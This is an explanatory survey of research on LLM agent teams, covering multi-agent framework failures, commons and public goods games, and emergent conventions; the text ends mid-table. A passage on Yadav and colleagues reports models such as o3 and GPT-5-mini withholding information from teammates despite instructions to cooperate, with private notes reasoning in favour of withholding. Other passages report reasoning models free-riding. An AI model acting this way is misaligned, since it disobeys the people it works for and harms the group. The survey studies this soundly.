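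In AgentVerse, one agent recruits experts for the task, the experts discuss it and act, and an evaluator checks the result. If the result falls short, the recruiter can change the group for the next round. This flexibility depends on the model formatting its output correctly. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase for comparing frameworks, examined an unusually bad case in which AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures were formatting errors that left no final answer. Recruitment was a notable source of these errors because the model had to list a set number of agents in a particular format.

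| Framework | Who talks to whom | What they pass on | What the designers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | One user and one assistant | The whole conversation | Prompts, message format and stopping rules |
| MetaGPT | Five roles, through a shared pool | Documents, diagrams and code | Roles, order of work and document formats |
| ChatDev | A different pair for each subtask | The agreed solution | Phases, subtasks and pairs |
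| AgentVerse | A recruited group, with an evaluator | Proposals and feedback | Stages and group size, but not the experts |

### How teams fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 execution traces from seven frameworks, recording step by step what the agents wrote and did. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates come from different tasks, so they don't show which framework is best.

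The researchers studied 150 traces closely to develop a list of 14 failures, and then used a language model to label traces on a larger scale. The failures fall into three classes:

- **System design:** agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, or don't know when to stop. For example, a user asks for a chess game that accepts moves such as "Qd4", and the team builds one that accepts grid coordinates.
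- **Misalignment between agents:** agents ignore one another, drift off the task, or fail to ask for or share information. For example, one agent knows that a login requires a phone number but doesn't mention it to a colleague who keeps trying an email address.
- **Verification:** agents finish too early or check the work badly. For example, a reviewer confirms that the chess program compiles and approves it without playing a game.

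Some of CAMEL's early problems reappear in this list, including trouble with stopping. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations, reports misalignment between agents at 32.3% and withheld information at only 0.8%. An agent in one of these teams gains nothing by keeping a phone number to itself, so withholding it is not a sign of selfishness.

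A list of failures also doesn't show which ones matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that verification failures strongly predicted an unsuccessful result, while repeated steps were common in successful runs too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a newer taxonomy from unsuccessful runs, so it can't show which failures are also common in successful ones. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. In the investigation tasks, Gemini-3-Flash had fewer failures than the other two models and was more accurate.

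### Is a team better than one agent with equal resources?

Cemri and colleagues noted that teams often gain very little over a single agent on popular benchmarks. When teams do perform better, the gain may come from extra computation. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls, so a fair comparison would let the single agent make more than one call too.

The simplest such baseline is to generate several answers to the same question and take the most common one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, compared teams with this method across nine published studies. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did no better than repeated answers.

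Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed data from Choi and colleagues (2025) in which five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the team would have done better to vote immediately.

The vote was also much cheaper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as

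KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. Here r is the share of one call's tokens that the answer takes up, and each agent rereads only the others' latest messages. If r is one half, five agents and two rounds cost as much as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 separate answers.

Discussion makes a group worse when it misleads more agents than it corrects. Suppose that each round corrects 20% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. A group that starts out 50% correct rises to 55%, because it gains 10 points from corrections and loses 5 to new errors. But a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The break-even point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. Real rates probably depend on how many of the other agents are right, which this calculation leaves out, but it suggests why better models may have less to gain from debate.

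There is also a more general argument. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything a single agent can read and M is a set of messages written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. However, this assumes that the single agent uses everything it reads. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered inputs, and a team that filters the material might then do better.

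Tran and Kiela tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. One team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and this team 36.5%. The team did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but the models barely reasoned with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

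Teams have a clearer opportunity when their members know different things. If three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd, any one or two of them can only guess, but all three can answer with certainty if they share what they saw and combine it correctly. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for multiple-choice questions among agents running on an open-weight model, their debate did worse than random guessing among the four options.

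### Where dividing the work still helps

In the broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same tools and step limit, which matches them less closely than giving them equal tokens would.

| Task | Change in success rate relative to a single agent |
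|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides up well, since one agent can look into regulation while others read company filings or the news. A team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, which is a relative gain of 81%. Agents that never exchanged a message still achieved a 57% gain. Most of the improvement in this case apparently came from covering more material at once, and a smaller part from coordination.

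In the Minecraft tasks, the team wasted steps when the work couldn't be usefully divided. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and makes the wall. The team had one agent do the crafting while two others used up steps without contributing anything, one by researching the recipe and the other by checking an inventory that everyone could already see.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. However, one team design raised performance on the workplace tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%. The software results are imprecise because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

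Programming can still benefit from a team if the problem breaks into parts that a computer can check. *WybeCoder* (2026) used GPT-5 to write programs with formal proofs of correctness. One of its systems splits a proof into subgoals and lets agents share their progress. Giving this team more model calls worked better than starting a second, independent team until the first had used about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting again was better after about 22 calls.

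The gains therefore seem to come from dividing the work, and there is much less evidence that job titles help. Tran and Kiela's specialists had distinct roles but worked on the same question with the same information, and the team had no advantage. The financial teams could search in several places at once. A team of agents is most promising when the task has separable parts, when its members have different information, or when there is too much material for one agent to handle.

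### One shared goal

The designers of these frameworks can fairly reply that they wanted agents to complete tasks reliably and never promised emergent cooperation. Hong and colleagues themselves distinguish MetaGPT, which borrows human working practices to produce better software, from projects that simulate human behaviour in open worlds. MetaGPT's agents have no more need to invent the requirements document for themselves than engineers at a software company do.

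This reply is weaker for CAMEL, because Li and colleagues also present it as a way to study the cooperative behaviour of a "society" of agents, although they limit the study to agents with common interests.

The same limit applies to the other three frameworks. When these teams succeed, they show that agents with a shared goal can divide up work. A team's failure isn't evidence of selfishness, because no agent can gain by defecting. To find out whether the same models would give something up for others, researchers have to put them in situations where cooperating leaves an agent worse off.

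## Do agents cooperate when cooperation costs them something?

An agent that shares a lake with others can fish less and leave more for everyone, but it alone gives up the extra catch, and it gets only part of the benefit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which simulates this social dilemma. Several later studies have reused or adapted it.

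### Five agents and a lake

Five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. It then reveals what each agent caught, and the agents can discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses and nobody can catch anything again. A run lasts up to 12 months.

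If a month starts with h tonnes and the agents catch x in total, the next month starts with

min(100, 2(h − x))

The fish left after each catch double, so the agents can catch half the fish in the lake each time without depleting the stock. When the lake is full, that is 50 tonnes, or 10 tonnes per agent.

If each of the five agents catches 12 tonnes of fish a month instead of 10, they empty the lake in three months. The first month's catch leaves 40 of the original 100 tonnes, which doubles to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which doubles to 40, and the agents take all of it in the third month. Each agent has then caught 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tonnes, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tonnes a month.

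Now suppose only one agent takes 12 tonnes in the first month and the others take 10. The next month starts with 96 tonnes, so the group can catch only 46 tonnes instead of 50 if the lake is to refill. If all five share this cut equally, each catches 0.8 tonnes less, which leaves the greedy agent 1.2 tonnes ahead over the two months and each of the others 0.8 tonnes behind.

Even a purely selfish agent has some reason to limit its catch, because overfishing now leaves it fewer fish to catch next month. The lake's survival therefore doesn't prove that the agents gave something up for one another.

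Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in two other scenarios, one where shepherds share a pasture and one where factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. The agents' architecture is based on Smallville's. The researchers worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards cooperation or greed.

### How the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each story. GPT-4o did best, and its agents kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. No group using the other eight models in the main results lasted the year, and most of these groups destroyed the resource in the first month. They had no chance to agree on a limit because the first harvest comes before the first conversation.

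Conversation helped the groups that lasted long enough to talk. When the researchers removed it for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. Agents that could talk usually settled on a limit at or below the safe one. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of what they said as negotiation and 45% as sharing information, and put only 1% in a category that included punishing others and making excuses.

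When the researchers asked single agents how much they would harvest, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. This is some evidence that cooperation emerged in the groups, since agents didn't reliably show the same restraint alone. However, the single agents answered a set of generated problems, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the survival rates.

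Talking can also lead a group to agree to act selfishly. *CollabSim* (2026) includes a trading game in which agents can either invest money privately, which is guaranteed to double it, or put it into a group pot. One run failed even though the agents understood one another well. They told one another that they were all investing privately because the doubling was "too reliable to risk on the group pot".

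Piatti and colleagues then tested how robust the cooperation was. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined, told to maximise its own profit without concern for anyone else. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a lot at first but cut back after the others talked to it. The drop in survival is only three runs out of 15, so its size is uncertain.

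### A hint that contains the answer

People often judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it, which moral philosophers and psychologists call universalisation. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence based on this idea to each agent's memory: "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month". On average, groups with this sentence lasted about four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

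The simulator calculates f(t) from the current stock and puts the number in the prompt. The paper's formula gives the safe catch for the whole group, but the sentence only makes sense with each agent's share, which is 10 tonnes in a full lake. The agents thus receive the answer to the hardest calculation in the game along with the moral idea, and comparing groups with and without the sentence can't show which of the two helped. To find out, researchers could ask some agents what would happen if everyone did the same, without giving a number, and give other agents the number without mentioning everyone.

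Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, left the hint out of their version of GovSim because they wanted to test a method of reasoning, and the hint would have supplied that reasoning to the agents.

The hint still helps show what the weaker models lacked. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery three times for each model. Without the hint, five GPT-4o-mini agents divided the whole stock equally instead of only the half that was safe to take, so they took 20 tonnes each and emptied the lake in the first month. With the hint, they lasted all 12 months and caught the maximum possible amount. GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B also went from lasting one or two months to lasting the full 12. These agents were apparently willing to respect a limit once they knew it. Both Llama-2 models still collapsed in the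 first month.

### Have newer models done better?

In the same reproduction, groups of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted the whole year in every run without the hint. Curvo and colleagues used only the fishery, which was also the easiest of the three stories for the original models, so the apparent improvement on the original 53.3% may be due to the choice of story. DeepSeek-V3 was the only new model to succeed without the hint, and the Qwen2.5 models they tested were small.

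Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then agreed to cut back after the others talked to it, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one run out of three, and with three it never did. The other agents' influence is limited here because the damage happens before they can object. It also depends on which model they use, since one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents was enough to end every run early.

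The tests from 2026 are harder because the agents can't talk. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its extended reasoning turned off. Ordinary agents survived for an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds, or about three rounds. (This measures how long groups lasted, so it isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, which is the share of runs that lasted to the end.)

Analysis of the first round shows that many agents overfished because they reasoned that the stock would grow back if they took half. That is correct for an agent fishing alone, but when five agents each request half of a 100-tonne stock, they request 250 tonnes in total. Asking agents to predict one another didn't reliably help. With one such method, survival fell to 16.4%, because an agent that expected the others to fish heavily had a reason to take fish before they did.

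Yuan and colleagues' own method raised survival to 85.2%. Before acting, each agent must state whether the group is drawing on the same resource and whether what one agent takes is lost to the others. It then takes the share that corresponds to its label, from A0 to A4. The resulting cooperation is largely engineered because the prompt includes an instruction to work out a division, though none to be generous. The remaining collapses usually happened in a single round, when the agents divided the whole stock by five instead of only the safe half. GPT-4o-mini's agents had made the same mistake.

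Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, replaced the fish with electricity. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 manage households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each household needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night more than it produces by day, or 11 in total. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. If S is the amount stored, K the capacity and r the rate of renewal, it gains

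rS(1 − S/K)

per round, which peaks at rK/4. With a capacity of 60 and r = 0.917, the peak is 13.75 kilowatt-hours, more than enough to cover the 11 that the households need. With r = 0.611 it is only 9.17. The agents then have to save about 1.8 kilowatt-hours between them each night, or less than half a kilowatt-hour each, to keep the reserve steady.

The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. When energy was plentiful, all three models kept the reserve healthy. In the scarcest condition, the reserve effectively ran out at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

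Draining the reserve wasn't in the agents' own interest unless they were impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish households would preserve the reserve, even in the scarcest condition, if they valued each later round at 95% of the one before, so that service ten rounds away counted for about 60% as much as service now. At 90%, service ten rounds away counts for about 35%, and selfish households drain the reserve much as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, but the researchers note that poor planning, misunderstanding of how the reserve refills or failure to coordinate could also produce this result.

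| Study | Models | Could agents talk? | Result without extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | GPT-4o, the best of 15 | Yes | Lasted the full year in 53.3% of runs across three stories |
| Curvo and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Lasted the full year in every fishery run |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | No | Lasted 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average |
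| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Grok-4.3 | No | Kept the reserve healthy in abundance, drained it in scarcity |

Newer models have not solved the problem, but the table doesn't show that progress has stopped. The 2026 tests removed the conversations that had helped earlier agents, and every model they used except Grok-4.3 was small or inexpensive. A fair comparison would run the original three stories, with conversation and without the hint, on the strongest models of each year.

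Other researchers have changed who makes the rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elected leaders to a shared-resource game, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives some agents more power than others, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write their own laws.

### Paying into a common fund

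Fishing less means giving up a gain. In a public goods game, the players instead decide how much of their own money to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. If N players each start with e tokens and player i contributes cᵢ, that player receives

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N

where α is the factor by which the fund multiplies contributions. The game is a dilemma when α is more than 1 but less than N.

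In a game with seven players, each starts with 20 tokens, and contributions to a shared fund are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 140 to 224 tokens and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the fund pays each player about 27.4 tokens, and the free-rider, who also kept 20, ends up with about 47.4. A player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the others do.

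Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used these numbers in a 15-round game. In each round, an agent first chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish each other and a group whose members can't. Each agent in the first group gets 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Every token spent either gives the recipient 1 token or takes away 3. The agents can't talk, and the program changes their names every round, so they can't build individual reputations.

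The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
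| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show the reasoning models, each of which contributed less on average than any chat model. The two o1 models mostly free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason may lead models to choose what is best for the individual and bad for the group.

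The results for o3-mini complicate this explanation. It is the only model that the researchers ran with different amounts of reasoning. With more reasoning, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its groups became poorer. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round with full cooperation, including the extra 20, and 40 with none. Contributions of 12.6 should produce about 47.5, but o3-mini at high effort averaged 37.0, less than agents would get if nobody contributed. The likely reason is punishment, since each instance takes 4 tokens from the group in total. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more, but it almost never punished and had the highest payoff of any model.

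The reasoning models also differ from the chat models in other parts of their training, so the gap between them may not come from reasoning. Results from 2026 are mixed. In the scarcest version of the energy game, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's average shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102, on a scale where 0 means that the reserve never fell below its best level for renewal. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3. "Free-riding" fairly describes the o1 models' behaviour in this game, but not that of reasoning models in general.

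### Cooperation over generations

A group can also become more or less cooperative over time if its members copy whoever is doing well. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* using the donor game, in which one agent decides how much to give another and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. The recipient doesn't give anything back directly, so the donor can benefit only if other agents see the gift and are later more generous to the donor, which is known as indirect reciprocity.

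After each generation of the donor game, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents joined after seeing the survivors' strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached much higher average scores than Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and GPT-4o agents did worst. When agents could spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two models didn't benefit. Runs with the same model sometimes turned out differently, so the first few strategies can matter a lot. GPT-4o was the best model in GovSim but the worst in the donor game, which suggests that how cooperative a model is depends on the game.

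Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied a similar idea to much larger groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain English and then turn them into code. They requested a collective attitude in half the prompts, using words such as "altruistic", and a selfish one in the other half. The models produced 9,216 strategies for a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a game in which enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster. Because the strategies were programs, the researchers could run groups of hundreds without querying a model for every move.

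They then simulated 512 people who use AI assistants. After each set of games, every user compares results with a random other user and may copy that person's choice of model and attitude. If the scores are πᵢ and πⱼ, on a scale from 0 to 1, user i copies user j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(πᵢ − πⱼ))

so a user copies someone with the same score half the time and someone with a much better score up to about 73% of the time. Over 2,000 generations, this slight preference for success has a large effect.

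| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In the public goods game, the fund doubles contributions regardless of group size, so a player gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and all-cooperator groups do so well that others copy them.

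This result shows which instructions people would end up giving if they copied whoever earned the most. It is not evidence that the three models are selfish, since the researchers asked for selfish strategies. However, the models interpreted the same instruction differently. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated in only 39% of the situations that Willis and colleagues tested, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

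### Unfamiliar situations

A model that does well in one game may have learned something that applies only to that game. The Concordia Contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested agents in several mixed-motive scenarios, where the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Entrants designed agents with the Concordia library, and the organisers placed those agents with unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to join a strike.

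*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest's agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The contest covers a wider range of social situations than a simulated fishery does, but its scores are harder to interpret. An agent can miss a deal that would benefit both sides because it is greedy or because it bargains badly. The entrants also designed how their agents should think, so a good score is partly due to that design.

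### Unable, unwilling or misled by the wording?

There is strong evidence that many agents get the arithmetic wrong. The hint helped several weak models, Qwen3.5 agents calculated as if they were fishing alone, and GPT-4o-mini agents divided all the fish in the lake among themselves. Piatti and colleagues also tested each model on the skills needed for GovSim. The ability to work out the safe limit from beliefs about what others would do explained 82% of the variation between models in how long their groups lasted. However, more capable models tend to be better at many things, so this correlation can't show that the skill made groups last longer.

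Wording matters as well, even when the arithmetic stays the same. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where the agents had to remove rubbish before it became unliveable. Only three of 11 models had kept the lake going in every run, but eight kept the house liveable in every run, including Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents, like people, were more concerned to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that the agents discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The models have presumably read a great deal about flatmates and cleaning rotas, and may have recognised a familiar solution. (Models may also recognise the classic games themselves.)

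Yuan and colleagues' ordinary agents survived 46.5% of the rounds in the fishery, 21.3% in the pasture and 11.7% by the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because agents have to keep track of two things, such as sheep and grass. If so, difficulty with the calculation explains some of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

It is harder to show that an agent could have cooperated and chose not to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten agents each hold different pieces of information and need pieces held by others to complete their tasks. They can see who has what, and they lose nothing by sending a copy. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks for what it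 needs, always shares and always submits finished work completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the program makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to share what others ask for, so a low score suggests that they aren't cooperating. When the program answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask for the right information and submit their work, so a low score suggests that they lack the ability. The table gives results as a percentage of the simple program's.

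| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share but poor at the task. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were the opposite. They did almost perfectly when they only had to look after their own tasks, but very badly when others depended on them. Overall scores were low for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so those scores alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

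Yadav and colleagues conclude that some capable models actively withhold information. They also read 8,807 of the private notes agents wrote before acting and found explicit reasoning in favour of withholding, although they acknowledge that a model's written reasons may not determine its choices. Their evidence is convincing for GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45% of requests even when other agents made them.

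The evidence that agents are unwilling to help is weaker for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests from other agents and completed half the possible tasks. Its score fell to 17.2% only when the program sent a request to every holder of every missing piece in every round. A model unwilling to help should have refused in both cases. o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests, which would be a failure of ability rather than unwillingness.

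The remedies fit the distinction fairly well. Clear step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had withheld information, so they evidently already knew how to share.

Agents lose nothing by sharing in this experiment, so an agent that shares is following an instruction, not making a sacrifice. The same approach could work in a fishery, where holding back means catching fewer fish. The program could tell each agent its safe catch, without mentioning the other agents, and let it decide whether to take more. An agent that understood the limit and still exceeded it would be choosing its own gain over the group's. But if an agent kept to the limit only when it knew the number, it would have been willing to cooperate all along.

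## Do conventions and institutions form without being written in?

A convention is a shared habit that could just as well have been different, such as shaking hands instead of bowing. People give up almost nothing by following it if others do too. An institution, such as a tax or an elected office, usually depends on people to pay, obey or punish. Researchers have looked for both in groups of agents. Conventions are easier to study because the experiments need few instructions, so the designers have less opportunity to write the result into them.

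### The naming game

A naming game tests whether members of a group who meet only in pairs all end up using the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each privately chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

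Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt describes a game with a single partner, so the agent has no information about a wider group. It has a reason to match its current partner, but gets no reward for agreement across the population.

Groups of all four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) nevertheless settled on one letter. All but Llama 2 did so by about the fifteenth round of play across the population. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

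A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, makes it easier to see how this happens. With Llama 3.1:

1. An agent with no memory chooses Q or M about equally often.
2. After a match, it repeats the same letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time.
3. It then meets someone else, who probably has a different history.
4. As its memory fills up, it has a small sample of what the group is doing. Agents that keep meeting M succeed with M and stay with it, which makes M more common for everyone else.

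The length of the agents' memory matters because, if they remembered only their last meeting, two agents that chose different letters would usually swap them, and the number using each letter would hardly change.

### A bias that appears only with experience

Neither letter is better than the other, so each should win about half the time. The table shows how often agents with no memory chose M, and how often whole groups settled on it.

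| Model | Agents with no memory choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time at first, yet all 40 of their groups ended up with it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence is weaker for Claude, whose groups split 26 to 14, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The letters also matter. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, they settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

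The bias comes from small differences in how agents respond to their past interactions. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched on Q and then met an M switched to M 93.6% of the time, while one that matched on M and then met a Q switched to Q only 84.1% of the time. For every 100 mismatched pairs of such agents, M gains nine or ten users, and the advantage builds up over many meetings.

The term "collective" is therefore slightly misleading. The researchers found these differences by giving a single agent various histories and recording its choices, so individual agents already have the bias. It does not show up when an agent is tested with an empty memory. The group produces the histories that bring the bias out and then amplifies it.

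The effect also occurs without instruction tuning. Agents running on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training chose one of two random strings 50.6% of the time at first and 63.0% of the time in their second interaction. Some preferences exist before any interaction. When the whole alphabet was available, Llama 3 agents strongly preferred A from the start, and their groups settled on it.

### How a minority changes the convention

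Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in which everyone had already agreed on one letter, and added committed agents that always used the other. For example, a group of 24 might contain five agents that always play Q and 19 that have only seen M. An ordinary agent meets a committed one about 22% of the time. By chance, about 7% of ordinary agents will have met at least three committed agents in their last five interactions. If some of them switch to Q, their next partners also see Q, and the change can spread. If there are too few committed agents, ordinary agents that switched mostly meet M and switch back.

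| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Claude's 21% is close, but the other models' thresholds range from zero to two-thirds. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q abandoned it for M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are less certain because they come from only three runs, with agents that remembered three interactions instead of five.

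### Agreement among a thousand agents

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on a study in which large groups of AI agents chose between two meaningless options. That study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), first appeared two years earlier and used models from that time.

A group starts evenly split between two options, such as "k" and "z". The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of what all the others currently support, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, receive no reward and have no instruction to agree. If N₊ of the N agents support one option and N₋ support the other, the majority is

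m = (N₊ − N₋)/N

and the probability that an agent picks the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where β is the "majority force". The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m = 0.2. If β is 0, an agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it chooses k about 60% of the time, and if β is 3, about 77% of the time.

A larger group needs a stronger force (β) to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that β has to exceed about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models β falls as the list gets longer, and the group size at which it drops below the required level is the model's limit.

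| Model | Approximate limit |
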